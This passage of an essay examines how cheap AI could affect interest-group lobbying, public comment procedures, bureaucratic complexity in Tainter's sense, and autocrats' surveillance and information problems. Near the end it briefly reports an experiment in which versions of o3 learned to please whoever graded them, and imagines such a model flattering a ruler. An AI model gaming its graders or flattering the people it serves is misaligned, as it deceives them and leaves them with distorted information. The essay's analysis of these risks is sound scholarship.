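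AI could make institutions unresponsive in another way if interest groups stopped conveying what people want. Suppose AI systems run most of the firms in a trade association and also decide what the association should lobby for, with revenue as their target. The owners see only their returns. The association would press the government as hard as before, but few people would have chosen its demands or even know about them. Olson's theory does not cover this case because he assumed that a lobby pursues its members' interests. His mechanism could produce the general indifference that Kulveit and colleagues fear only if lobbies stopped pursuing those interests.

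### When organising becomes cheap

AI lowers the cost of almost all lobbying paperwork, from reading a draft law to writing a detailed objection. That could help the groups that Olson thought could never organise. Suppose a rule costs 9,999 tenants $100 a year each and one tenant stands to lose $5,000. If the lawyers and analysts for a campaign against it cost $200,000, nobody will pay for it alone, and free riding will probably defeat any attempt to share the bill. If AI cuts the cost to $3,000 and the campaign is sure to succeed, the tenant with the most to lose gains by paying for everything, and the other 9,999 benefit too. Olson described this pattern, in which the member with the largest stake provides for the rest. As costs fall, more groups will have a member with enough at stake to pay for the whole campaign.

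AI could also weaken rational ignorance. *How Rich Countries Die* observes that an interest group can hide a favour in a 1,000-page tax code but not in a three-page one. An AI assistant that reads the whole code and tells a household how much each loophole costs it would make such favours a little harder to hide.

But AI lowers costs for small groups too. If preparing a case for a favour used to cost the four care firms $100,000, they would have pursued only favours worth more than that. At $2,000, dozens of minor exemptions become worth requesting. Groups that once needed years to find leaders and agree on a position might also do it in weeks, which would speed up the accumulation that Olson described. Once anyone can produce a polished argument, things that AI does not make easier to arrange, such as a private meeting with the minister or a job for a retiring official, may count for more.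 Small, rich groups are better placed to arrange those.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which officials or reputable outside sources blamed AI for a surge in the number or length of requests to governments. Some German social courts, for instance, largely attributed a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to claims written with AI. The more severe cases mostly involved money claims, lawsuits and objections to tax valuations, where people who win keep the gain. This roughly fits Olson's logic, because AI removes the effort and expense of acting but does not give anyone a larger share of a common benefit. The study cannot prove this, since it includes only surges that somebody had noticed and publicly linked to AI, and it draws no causal conclusions.

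AI could also break up old interest groups by making their services unnecessary. Max Molden, writing on the economics site Econlib in 2026, gave the example of German tax advisers, who earn their living from a complicated tax code and so have a reason to oppose a simpler one. If software could handle the code for almost nothing, their income would shrink, and so would their lobbying budget. Molden expects them to fight back first, perhaps by demanding that a certified professional approve every return that AI prepares. Such a demand would fit implication 7. A human check may still be useful even if a lobby supports it, and few Australians would object to one after Robodebt.

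### The companies that supply the AI

The firms that sell AI to governments could become an interest group. Only a few companies make the most capable models, so they already meet Olson's condition of small numbers and would not need decades to organise. Their business with governments is already large. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, notes that US federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in an inventory updated in April 2026, including 445 classed as high-impact. At the same time, the federal government was cutting its expert staff.

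Suppose an agency pays one supplier $10 million a year, and a rival offers the same service for $8 million. Moving the records, testing the new system and retraining staff would cost $9 million. The agency would need four and a half years to recover that, so a minister who expects to serve for three has no financial reason to switch. The supplier can keep charging more than its rival and spend part of the difference lobbying for rules that make switching harder, such as a lengthy approval process for new systems. If the agency has also dismissed the officials who used to do the work, it cannot threaten to go back to them. Schmitz and colleagues mention dependence on a provider as a risk when governments use AI agents to handle requests from other people's agents.

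A supplier that charges by the case would also have the same reason as tax advisers to dislike simple rules, since a benefit that everyone received automatically would need no software to judge applications. This is an inference from Olson's premises, and it is too early to test. Competition might prevent the problem, particularly if governments bought from more than one supplier and kept their records in a form that any supplier could use. Suppliers might also want simpler rules if they were paid a fixed fee and had to cover the cost of complexity themselves.

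### What a costly comment reveals

Under a US procedure called notice and comment, a federal agency publishes a draft rule and must consider written comments from anyone, including interest groups, before it issues the final rule. If the agency ignores a significant comment, a court may strike down the rule. The procedure explicitly ties agencies to the people their rules affect. In 2026, two scholars disagreed in the online magazine Pax Machina about how AI will change it.

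Nicholas Caputo, who teaches AI governance at Johns Hopkins, argued in an essay that AI could improve how government bureaucracies perceive, reason and decide, and make their decisions easier for outsiders to understand. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), the economist James Broughel replied that better tools do not change what officials want. He expects AI to make government more active but no more effective, unless reforms hold agencies accountable for results.

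Broughel's main example was comments on proposed federal rules. He cites a survey of 52 federal program offices by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. Almost all of them said that comments had led to at least some substantive changes in their final rules. Broughel thinks comments were useful partly because they took effort to write. A detailed one required expert knowledge and often a lawyer's time, so few people would send one unless they had something at stake and something worth telling the agency. The effort gave officials evidence of both, which they had no other way to get.

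Suppose a good comment costs $2,000 to prepare, and an agency receives 50, all from people who know the subject. Its staff can read every one. Then AI cuts the cost of a comment that looks equally good to $1, and the agency receives 5,000, including the same 50 informed ones. If the staff can study only 500 and cannot tell in advance which are informed, they will study about five of the 50. An engineer who used to spend two days taking measurements before writing now has a one in ten chance that anyone will study the result, and may not bother next time. The share of informed comments then falls further, and the agency has even less reason to read the comments it receives.

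Broughel compares this to the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons". Used-car buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer only an average price. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, so the average quality drops, and buyers then offer even less.

The old cost of commenting had an important flaw as a filter, because it screened for wealth as well as knowledge. Broughel himself notes that the largest regulated firms have long dominated the procedure, and that some flood agencies with technical material that others cannot afford to answer. A tenant with $1,500 at stake would not have spent $2,000 on a comment, however much she knew about the building. Agencies do not always follow the expensive comments either. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that they often cite comments they reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. One explanation in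 that literature is that citing these comments helps an agency defend its rule in court while leaving it free to decide as it likes.

Comments that take little effort to write also do less harm when officials can check them. If a comment points out an arithmetic error in the agency's cost estimate, officials can check the arithmetic regardless of who wrote the comment or how long it took. The problem is greater for facts that only the sender knows, such as how often a valve fails in a particular plant. An agency could have AI read all 5,000 comments and sort them by argument, but the text alone would not show which measurements anyone had actually taken.

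### Eighteen million fake comments

Public comments were easy to fake before language models could write them. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) repealed its net neutrality rules, which had stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments on the repeal, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake.

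*New York Attorney General* (Arbel, 2021), an Associated Press story on the findings, traces more than 8.5 million of the fake comments to a $4.2 million campaign funded by Broadband for America, an industry group whose members included AT&T and the main cable and wireless trade associations. Each fake comment cost about 50 cents. The firms the group hired copied names and addresses they already had and reported that these people had agreed to join the campaign. One firm used information stolen in a data breach. According to the industry's internal documents, the aim was to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for repealing net neutrality rules. The attorney general found no evidence that the broadband companies knew directly of the fraud. Three of the hired firms agreed to pay $4.4 million in penalties.

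On the other side, a 19-year-old in California sent more than 7.7 million comments in favour of net neutrality. One person without an organisation nearly matched the volume of an industry with millions of dollars to spend. This is only a partial success for anyone who hopes that cheap technology will even out Olson's imbalance between small groups and large ones, because neither side's total was evidence of what the public wanted. Officials had to find the roughly four million genuine comments among more than four times as many fakes.

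Governments can deal with such floods in several ways, some of which would weaken the procedure further. Schmitz and colleagues report that authorities in Germany and Japan dismissed AI-assisted responses to public consultations in batches, and that Japan also blocked submissions from certain internet addresses. The Australian government considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. Fees and similar obstacles work quickly, but they deter poor people most, so they would restore well-funded groups' earlier advantage. Identity checks would stop people from using stolen names, but they wouldn't stop a million real people from each letting an AI assistant object to every rule.

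### Can AI check the agencies?

Broughel warned of "scrutability theater", in which agencies use AI to make a show of openness while carrying on as before. In a short note above Broughel's article, Caputo agreed that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reforms are probably necessary. But he thought AI might itself create those incentives, because Congress, the courts and the public could use advanced AI to examine agencies' decisions directly.

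His longer legal article explains why he thinks this would be new. Since the nineteenth century, governments have needed experts to regulate complicated things. Judges and legislators have been unable to follow the experts' work, so they have required records and reasons instead, and these procedures have piled up. The Environmental Protection Agency recently took three years to change one number, its limit for fine particles in the air, and had to process 700,000 comments and publish a 200-page explanation. AI could let an outsider question such a record with little effort, for example by finding the assumption on which the conclusion depends.

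Caputo proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system they use in a decision, covering its purpose, tests and version changes. If an update in effect changed the rule the system applied, the agency would have to go through a new public procedure. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their AI against set standards. These requirements would also help with dominant suppliers, because a supplier could no longer change how an agency treats people simply by releasing a new version.

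Broughel's main objection is that an agency's published reasons may not be its real ones. Robodebt supports this objection, since officials hid the averaging from a cabinet committee and hid the legal doubts about it from the Ombudsman. An AI system that read only the documents officials chose to release would have missed both. It might have done better with material the department did not control, such as copies of complaints that recipients had also sent to someone outside it.

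Checking the agencies would also benefit everyone, so Olson's question of who will pay applies here too. Members of Congress have staff to do this, but lobbies compete for their attention. Courts act only when somebody sues, and people who each lose a small amount rarely do unless a law firm takes on the risk, as one did over Robodebt. AI could make such cases much cheaper to prepare, and a judge has to rule on a lawsuit, whereas an official can set a comment aside. This advantage would last only as long as the courts could keep up. In the German social courts, some AI-assisted submissions ran to more than 4,000 pages.

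## Complexity and its diminishing returns

A court that receives 4,000-page submissions will probably hire more clerks, buy software or set a page limit, and it will then have to pay for and supervise whatever it has added. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, the archaeologist Joseph Tainter (1988) argued that whole societies respond to problems in this way and eventually become fragile as a result. Olson blamed rigid institutions on groups that pursue their own advantage, but in Tainter's theory a long series of sensible solutions can do similar damage even if nobody is selfish.

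### Why each solution costs more than the last

Tainter starts from the premise that societies are organisations for solving problems. They usually solve them by becoming more complex, adding specialists, offices, rules and levels of command. All of these require energy, in the broad sense of food, fuel and labour or the money to buy them, so a more complex society uses more energy per person.

The theory depends most on diminishing returns on complexity, Tainter's claim that each further layer of organisation solves less and uses more resources. People first try the solutions that are most general and need the fewest resources, and turn to more demanding ones when those run out. Suppose a tax office pays its inspectors $100,000 a year each. The first ten go after the most blatant evasion and recover $10 million. The next ten recover $2 million from harder cases. Ten more recover $800,000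 but are paid $1 million, so they increase the tax collected and still leave the state $200,000 worse off.

Tainter (2006), in *Social complexity and sustainability*, gives examples of diminishing returns from several fields. The basic research behind penicillin cost no more than $20,000, and the diseases that remain are harder to cure. According to a 1924 Soviet study, each of the first two years of schooling raised a worker's skills by 14.5%, the third by 8%, and the next three by 4 to 5% each. Tainter also divides American life expectancy by the share of national output spent on health, and finds that this ratio fell by nearly 60% between 1930 and 1982. This ratio exaggerates the decline, because no health system could double life expectancy each time its budget doubled.

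Solutions also accumulate. Existential Crunch's *Mapping out collapse research* gives the example of sewers, which a city has to monitor, repair and extend for as long as people live there. Tainter's 1988 book takes another example from Olson. When legislators write a tax rule, lobbyists look for loopholes and regulators try to close them. Each round adds more rules and more specialists to deal with them.

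A society with falling returns on complexity becomes vulnerable because it spends its reserves on everyday running costs and has little left for an unusually bad harvest or a large invasion. Its people also pay more and more for the same services, and some decide they would do better without the central government. They may rebel, break away, or not bother to defend it. Tainter uses "collapse" only for a substantial loss of complexity within a few decades, in a society that had kept its former level for more than a generation or two. A new energy source or technology can raise the returns on complexity again, but in his view only for a time. Societies very rarely simplify themselves on purpose, although the Byzantine Empire did so in the seventh century.

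The burden of complexity can restrain its growth only if the people who add complexity notice the burden. Tainter wrote in 2006 that in a hierarchy they often do not, because the benefits tend to go to those at the top while the burden falls on those at the bottom. The southern care agency's application form may have grown in this way. Each question may have prevented a real fraud or mistake when staff added it, but the burden fell on the 19 people who gave up on the form, and the agency's accounts did not record it.

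### The price of keeping Rome as it was

Rome is the best documented of Tainter's historical cases. Conquest paid very well at first. In 167 BC the Romans seized the treasury of the king of Macedonia and stopped taxing themselves. In 130 BC they annexed the kingdom of Pergamon, in what is now Turkey, and the state's budget rose from 100 million to 200 million sesterces. But they could loot a treasury only once, and afterwards they had to fund each province's government and defense from its yearly harvests.

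Taxes on farming barely covered ordinary administration, so emperors paid for emergencies by putting less silver in the coins. Nero began this in AD 64 by cutting the denarius from 98% to 93% silver, and two centuries later the currency was worthless. Between 235 and 284 the empire had 26 legitimate emperors, perhaps 50 usurpers and almost constant war. The emperors Diocletian and Constantine rescued it by doubling the army and building a larger government, which dictated people's occupations and made whole villages liable for their members' taxes. According to Tainter, peasants then fled their land to escape the taxes, and the population could not recover from earlier plagues. In 476 Germanic troops whom the government could no longer pay overthrew the last emperor in Italy.

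The extra soldiers and officials brought in no new wealth. The empire was spending more to stay roughly as it had been. Tainter adds that overtaxed peasants did little to resist the invaders. If so, the late empire weakened itself by neglecting the people it depended on, as we would expect from the argument about taxpayers and soldiers.

### What historians and archaeologists dispute

Much of this picture of economic decline is now in doubt. Historians inferred it largely from third-century inflation and fourth-century trouble with taxes. Since the 1970s, according to an article on History News Network, archaeologists have had more direct evidence from surveys of the ancient pottery that modern ploughs bring to the surface. The historian Peter Heather says these surveys show that the countryside in most provinces was busier in the fourth century than ever before, though not in Italy or parts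 of the far north. If he is right, farmers can hardly have been deserting the land in large numbers. Jongman (2007), in *Gibbon Was Right*, defends the older view that the Roman economy declined and fell, against historians who prefer to speak of transformation.

Some of the new evidence fits Tainter's point about lost reserves. Residua's *The Buoyant but Plateaued Economy* (2009), an extract from Heather's book on the fall of Rome, describes farming in many provinces as already producing all it could. Taxes had risen steeply a century earlier to pay for new armies, so by 400 there was probably little left to fund larger ones. But Heather sees little sign of serious trouble with taxpayers before the 440s, which makes it harder to believe that the population had given up on the empire.

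Other critics question whether the western empire collapsed at all. Haldon, Chase and colleagues (2020) describe a mostly gradual change that differed by region. Barbarians sacked cities, but most people carried on as before most of the time. When the western empire faded in the later fifth century, most of its inhabitants had never known it at full strength, and they tended to see the old world as continuing under new rulers. *How Civilizations Fall* describes a 310-year decline through a series of crises, each followed by a period of stability at a simpler level. Neither account fits a definition of collapse that allows only a few decades.

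The anthropologist Edmund Leach attacked Tainter's method in *Sudden losses of complexity*, published in the London Review of Books. He found the argument circular, because Tainter defines collapse as the loss of complexity and then explains it by complexity. Leach also complained that much of the book's history is guesswork about societies that left few records, and that Tainter ignored the many cases he left out, including most of the later history of China and Japan. Tainter conceded that a quantitative test was impossible, since no ancient society kept the necessary accounts. Without such a test, nobody can tell how many societies had falling returns and survived.

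The theory's claims about how organisations behave day to day are easier to accept. Organisations tend to use up their easiest solutions first, and they usually add rules more readily than they remove them. No one has proved that this has brought down whole societies.

### A model society of 400

A computer model can show whether Tainter's mechanism would lead to collapse under stated rules, though it cannot settle what happened to Rome. Schunck, Wiedermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamic Network Model of Societal Complexity and Resilience*, built one with 400 nodes, each representing a small, long-lived group such as a family line. Random links represent lasting ties between the groups, such as those formed at work. Every node starts as a labourer. Some later become administrators, who produce nothing themselves but make the labourers they are linked to more productive.

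At each step, the society's output is

E = R(N_L + N_C^1.05)

where N_L is the number of uncoordinated labourers and N_C the number of coordinated ones, meaning those with a link to at least one administrator. The exponent of 1.05 is the benefit of coordination: 100 coordinated labourers produce as much as 126 uncoordinated ones. R stands for shocks. The program draws it at random at every step, usually close to its maximum of 1 but occasionally far lower, as in a bad harvest.

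In the runs that Schunck and colleagues describe in detail, each of the society's 400 nodes needs one unit of output. Whenever output falls short, the society appoints one more administrator, choosing the coordinated labourer with the most links, but it has no rule for dismissing anyone.

The first administrators have many links and bring many labourers into the coordinated group, so output rises. Later ones mostly reach labourers who already have an administrator, and a second administrator adds nothing, but every appointment removes a producer. If 2% of all possible pairs are linked and R is 1, Schunck and colleagues' approximation gives an output of about 420 with 40 administrators, 383 with 100 and 259 with 200. As output falls, shortfalls become more frequent, and each one leads to another appointment. In the basic version, this usually continues until all 400 nodes are administrators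 and nobody produces anything.

A larger benefit from coordination lengthened survival more than anything else in the model. The society also needed a minimum density of links, but links beyond that minimum made no difference. Letting nodes switch at random between labour and administration also helped, since it sent some administrators back to productive work. With 400 nodes, survival times became very long when at least one node switched per step on average. Slower switching could shorten survival, because it spread administration through the network early without later returning enough administrators to productive work.

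Survival in the model is a low standard, however, because a society counts as collapsed only when it produces nothing. In one run with frequent switching, the society was still going after 5,000 steps, with slightly more than half of its nodes in administration. It produced only about 0.5 units per node, half of what it needed. It was very stable in the sense that it persisted, but at every step it faced a shortage and responded in the only way it could, even though that had long since stopped helping.

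Schunck and colleagues call their approach highly conceptual. Their model leaves out competition and resource depletion, and the society in it can shrink its administration only by chance. They justify this last choice with Tainter's claim that societies rarely simplify on purpose, so the model is a way to work out the consequences of his theory and is not independent evidence for it.

Bardi, Falsini and Perissi, in *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse* (2018), modelled the same theory differently, representing society as a chain of energy stocks that feed one another like the levels of a food chain. In their model, decline was often faster than growth, and cutting the bureaucracy did not restore earlier output. If real societies behave like this, simplifying early helps much more than simplifying late.

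### When administrators cost almost nothing

The formula for output can also illustrate what might change if the administrators were AI systems, though this illustration is not a result from the paper. Suppose R is 1 and a single administrator can coordinate every labourer. With no administrators, the society produces 400. With one, it produces about 538, because coordination makes the remaining 399 labourers much more productive. With 100 human administrators, only 300 people are left to labour and output is about 399, which erases the whole gain.

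AI administrators would take nobody from the labour force. All 400 people could work, and they would produce about 540, minus the running cost of the AI:

| Administrators | Output if they are people | Output if they are AI and cost 1 unit each | Output if they are AI and cost 0.01 units each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 1 | 538 | 539 | 540 |
| 60 | 455 | 480 | 539 |
| 100 | 399 | 440 | 539 |
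| 140 | 343 | 400 | 538 |
| 14,000 | – | – | 400 |

The gain lasts until there are about 140 AI administrators at a cost of 1 unit each, or about 14,000 at 0.01.

The spiral also slows when administrators need fewer resources. With one human administrator, the society meets its need of 400 unless R falls below about 0.74, which happens in roughly one step in 90. With 60 human administrators, it falls short in one step in seven, and with 100 it falls short in every step, even when R is at its maximum, so each appointment makes the next one more likely. If the administrators are AI and use 0.01 units each, shortfalls are almost as rare with 100 of them as with one. The society would still appoint another after every shortfall, and every administrator after the first would be useless in this example, but nothing would force it to stop for a very long time.

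If expense used to force institutions to simplify, cheap AI could postpone the crisis while the rules kept growing. In *On the Retreat of the Enshittification of University Bureaucracy*, the philosopher Eric Schliesser (2025) accepts that AI could make routine paperwork cheaper and reduce the number of layers in a bureaucracy. He concludes that skilful use of AI may help a society put off Tainter's downward spiral, provided that experts can catch the AI's dangerous errors. A society that let the institutions that train experts decay would lose this benefit and could bring on its own collapse.

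Experts can catch errors only in rules they can understand. Two rules may each be reasonable and still conflict, so someone has to check them against each other. Fifty rules make 1,225 pairs, which a person checking one pair a minute could finish in about 20 hours. Five hundred rules make 124,750 pairs, or about a year of full-time work, and 10,000 rules would take about 400 years. An agency that relied on its staff for this work would run into trouble long before it had 10,000 rules. Using AI might avoid that problem, but the staff would gradually lose the ability to tell whether the AI had checked the rules properly.

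People outside the agency would have trouble too. A claimant could not tell which rule had caused a refusal, and a legislator could not predict what an amendment would do. An AI system could explain both, perhaps very well, but the claimant and the legislator would have to trust its explanation or ask a second system to check it.

The illustration leaves out the time people spend obeying rules, including those written by AI, which might bring the crisis back. Suppose that each AI administrator costs nothing to run, but its rules take 0.1% of every worker's time, or about two hours a year. About 250 administrators would then use up the whole gain, because everyone would spend a quarter of their working time on compliance. Officials might not see this coming, since Tainter describes burdens of this kind as invisible to decision-makers. People could also hand compliance forms to their own AI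 assistants, which would save them a great deal of trouble and remove one more reason to object to the forms.

### Using AI to cut rules

AI could also simplify rules by taking over the tedious search for those that contradict one another or no longer serve a purpose. In 2025 San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, used an AI tool from Stanford University to find where the city's laws required officials to write reports, and then proposed abolishing or changing many of those requirements. That July the governor of Virginia, Glenn Youngkin, ordered a review in which AI would scan the state's regulations for contradictions and repetition.

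In the San Francisco case, AI did the searching and people decided what to cut. This deals with the problem of volume, since no city lawyer has time to read an entire code looking for forgotten duties. It helps less with rules that somebody wants to keep. The four care firms, for example, would defend their certificate just as hard if an AI tool had identified it as pointless.

A shorter rule is not always easier to understand. A legislature could replace 300 pages of benefit rules with one sentence telling an AI system to treat every claimant fairly. But the complexity would then move into the AI, where claimants could no longer read it. Policy on Dutch student grants moved into software in much the same way.

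Some complexity is also useful to the people an institution serves. One reader replied to Schliesser that most added administration works, and that without it researchers would have to negotiate contracts and keep accounts themselves. The Dutch childcare rule that reclaimed €10,000 over a missing €200 was simple, but a fairer rule would have needed a way to calculate partial repayments and an exception for hardship. Ashby's law also limits how far rules can be simplified. AI could let an institution remove the rules that help nobody while keeping the distinctions its claimants need, but only if someone could tell the two apart.

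An institution would also need a motive to simplify. San Francisco had a good one, because city staff spent time writing reports that few people read. If AI could write them for almost nothing, the city would have much less reason to abolish them.

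## Would an unresponsive institution last?

Cheap AI may free an institution from the running costs that used to force institutions to simplify, but running out of money is only one way an unresponsive institution can end. People have also overthrown such institutions, left them, defeated them in war and turned against them from inside. How long an AI-managed institution could keep neglecting people depends on how many of these dangers it still faces.

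### What has ended unresponsive institutions

AI probably does most to weaken revolt. Rebels have to find one another and gather in large numbers before the police can stop them, and a government that wanted to watch everyone used to need a huge force of informers. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), AI has dramatically reduced the money and labour needed for this surveillance. Rebels can use AI too. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Truex interviewed Molly Roberts and Jennifer Pan, two scholars of Chinese censorship who remembered when people expected social media to topple dictators. Activists used it to organise, but governments also used it for repression, and Roberts thinks both sides will use AI in the same way.

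Losing people used to hurt governments badly. Around three million people left East Germany before 1961, when it built the Berlin Wall, largely to stop the loss of doctors, engineers and other workers it could not replace. A government that relied on AI for such work could let these people leave, and would then have fewer people to support. Companies, by contrast, could lose people more easily because of AI, as long as they have competitors and need customers, since an AI assistant that compares insurers and fills in the forms makes it easier to leave a bad one.

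In 1789 Louis XVI summoned the Estates-General, an assembly that had not met for 175 years, because the French crown was almost bankrupt. AI could put off such a crisis by bringing in revenue and doing officials' work for less. But controlling people is still expensive. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) cites a Taiwanese institute's estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan on domestic security in 2019, more than its official military budget of 1,189.9 billion. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, thinks it is unclear whether AI has reduced this spending. In a model by Gomes (2026), a deeply autocratic regime could keep AI advancing quickly if its surveillance worked well, but AI declined and output and welfare fell if surveillance worked badly.

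Defeat by a rival has sometimes forced reform. Russia freed its serfs in 1861, five years after it lost the Crimean War, partly because its rulers had seen the limits of an army of conscripted serfs. AI does not make rivals any less dangerous, but a government that lost a war fought mainly by drones would have more reason to buy better drones than to give its people more freedom.

Splits among rulers are harder to judge. In August 1991 a group of Soviet leaders tried to seize power in Moscow and failed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the building where their opponents had gathered. Truex quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who thinks that the need for human enforcers limits every current autocracy and that AI could remove this limit. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI’s Last-Mile Problem*, points out that surveillance is not enforcement, and that rulers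 still rely on people who can shirk, defect or disobey. Both may be right, since Lian is describing the present and Amodei a possible future. According to an article in Lawfare, AI policing is likely to concentrate power among fewer and fewer people. Fewer people could then refuse an order, but each would be more dangerous to the others. If three officials controlled a country's security systems, for example, two of them might quickly depose the third.

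An ordinary agency faces milder versions of these dangers. Voters can remove the ministers behind it, its clients can go elsewhere, the treasury can cut its budget, another agency can take over its work, and its staff can leak to journalists. The southern care agency would be safe from nearly all of them if AI agents did its work. The people it neglects are few and scattered and have no other agency to turn to. It saves money each time one of them gives up, and it would have no human staff to leak.

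### The autocrat's information problem

On 21 December 1989 the Romanian ruler Nicolae Ceauşescu stepped onto a balcony in Bucharest to address a crowd that party officials had assembled. The crowd jeered. He was visibly shocked, and four days later a firing squad shot him and his wife. Ceauşescu had run a repressive regime since the 1960s, yet he apparently had no idea how unpopular he was, as Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024) note in *Is There Really a Dictator’s Dilemma?*

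The economist Ronald Wintrobe thought that the more people fear a repressive ruler, the less they dare to say anything that might displease him. A very powerful ruler therefore knows little about what they think and has reason to feel insecure. In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, Wintrobe (1998) gives the example of the Roman emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. When Greek cities sent him every prize they had for it, he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music.

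A revolution may surprise the people as much as the ruler. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) proposed an explanation for unexpected revolutions a few months before several took place in Eastern Europe. People who come to dislike their government tend to hide it as long as the opposition looks weak, which Kuran calls preference falsification. A government can therefore look unshakeable and then lose its support after a slight rise in the opposition's apparent size.

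Suppose everyone in a town of 100 people dislikes the government. One person protests whatever the others do. The second and third would each join if they saw two people protesting, the fourth if she saw three, the fifth if he saw four, and so on up to the hundredth, who would need to see 99. Only one person is protesting, so nobody joins, and the town looks loyal. Then the police arrest the second person's brother, and she becomes willing to join a single protester. That makes two, which brings in the third person, then the fourth, and soon the whole town is protesting. The government could hardly have predicted this, since 99 people had looked equally content the day before.

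Repressive rulers are not necessarily doomed. Gehlbach and colleagues point out that repression also makes it cheaper to crush a challenge, because the ruler already pays the security forces. In their model, a ruler sees signs of either support or discontent and decides whether to call out the troops. An opposition then decides whether to revolt. A popular ruler always sees signs of support, but an unpopular one sometimes sees them too, more often in a more repressive regime. A revolt succeeds only if the ruler is unpopular and has not called out the troops.

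Suppose that 40 of every 100 rulers are popular, and that the opposition rises only if its chance of winning is above 30%. With some illustrative numbers for the rest, the model gives these results for a ruler who sees support:

| Repression | Share of unpopular rulers who see support | Chance that a ruler who sees support is unpopular | Cost of calling out the troops, as a share of what power is worth | Result |
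|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 20% | 23% | 80% | The opposition stays at home, and the ruler is safe without troops |
| Moderate | 50% | 43% | 50% | The ruler gambles and keeps the troops in barracks, the opposition rises, and he falls if he is unpopular |
| Heavy | 90% | 57% | 10% | The ruler calls out the troops every time and survives |

Ceauşescu's fate fits that of a moderately repressive regime. A heavily repressive ruler knows even less about his people than Ceauşescu did, but he can treat every cheering crowd as a threat.

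In the model, if AI meant that the moderate ruler lost only 10% by using force, rather than 50%, he would call out the troops every time and never fall, even though he still could not tell whether people hated him. His ignorance endangers him only while he has much to lose by using force. AI could therefore keep an unresponsive government in power without solving the autocrat's information problem.

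Agencies in democracies have a similar problem when people fear or distrust them. Many claimants will keep quiet if they think a complaint will bring an audit, or that a minister's office will pass their details to journalists, as happened during Robodebt. Complaints may then fall while anger rises, and a manager who tracks complaints will think the service has improved.

### Can surveillance replace honest answers?

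The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that machine learning would suit dictators. Their wish to collect all information in one place had been a handicap in the twentieth century, but it might become a decisive advantage once machines could process that information. *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) argued the opposite. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain’t what it’s cracked up to be*, Farrell (2023) restates the argument that officials whose careers depend on a statistic will doctor it, and that software that learns from doctored statistics will repeat the error. Democracies have biased software too, but they have more critics who can expose the bias. Farrell concedes that the argument was plausible but unproven.

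In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang tested a related idea on 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, using a Chinese social media company's model that scores posts for political sensitivity. He found that the AI censored less accurately as repression increased, especially during political crises. People had censored themselves, so the AI had seen few examples of what they would say once they were angry enough to speak. According to Farrell, training it on more Chinese posts hardly helped, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, where they could speak freely, improved it significantly.

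Even that source is limited. Law notes that people inside China use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear on foreign sites. Companies still employ human censors to judge doubtful cases. In late 2022, protesters against China's covid lockdowns held up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to look for.

*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes another difficulty. Suppose that software scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats to the regime, and is right about 99% of people in each group. It will probably catch all ten, but it will also flag about 10,000 innocent people. If officials pursue everyone it flags, they make enemies of people who had been loyal. Raising the threshold for flagging someone would spare more innocent people but miss more of the real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect governments to swing between pursuing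 too many people and pursuing too few, as China did when it enforced Covid lockdowns rigidly for almost three years and then abandoned most of the rules within weeks of the protests against them.

They also claim, too strongly, that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. If the software wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000, the list would have about 110 names, and a police force could investigate them all. AI could also recheck the 10,000 more closely for much less than detectives would cost. It is harder to answer their other point, that citizens change their behaviour once they learn what the software looks for, and that local officials adjust the data to please their superiors. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned the health codes of bank depositors red, as if they were a covid risk, to stop them travelling to a protest about their frozen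 savings.

Still, there is good evidence that surveillance helps rulers. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues compared records of unrest across China since the early 2010s with government contracts for facial recognition. Local unrest led governments to buy more of the technology, and the purchases reduced later unrest.

This finding is compatible with Yang's, because Beraja and colleagues measured whether people protested, while Yang measured whether software could recognise dissent in what they wrote. A government could get better at preventing protest and, partly as a result, worse at finding out what people want, since protests are one way it learns this. China relaxed its covid rules in December 2022 after street protests, although economic strain was also mounting. It then detained some of the protesters, which would discourage them from protesting again.

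Iran shows that a government can survive mass protests without good information or effective surveillance. It had installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but they did not prevent millions of people from protesting in January 2026. The protests surprised the regime because its information was poor, but according to Anastasopoulos and Lian, it survived through extreme violence, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

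More capable AI might narrow the gap in what rulers know. The language models of 2026 should be better at decoding puns than the software Yang tested. People might also tell an AI assistant things they would never tell an official, at least until they suspected it of passing them on. And an AI adviser could be both loyal and competent, which would spare a ruler from having to choose between the two. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* models how that choice can lead dictators to disastrous decisions. In the model, repression makes losing power worse for the ruler, who then picks loyal subordinates over able ones and makes worse mistakes. But if an AI adviser had learned to please whoever graded it, as versions of o3 did in the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, it would flatter the ruler as the Greeks flattered Nero.

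### Old states and old companies

If neglecting people weakens an institution, and institutions become more neglectful as they age, then older ones should be more likely to end. In *The vulnerability of aging states* (2023), Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues looked for this pattern using survival analysis, a method for studying the risk of death in people and of breakdown in machines. Their data covered 324 premodern states over five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*.

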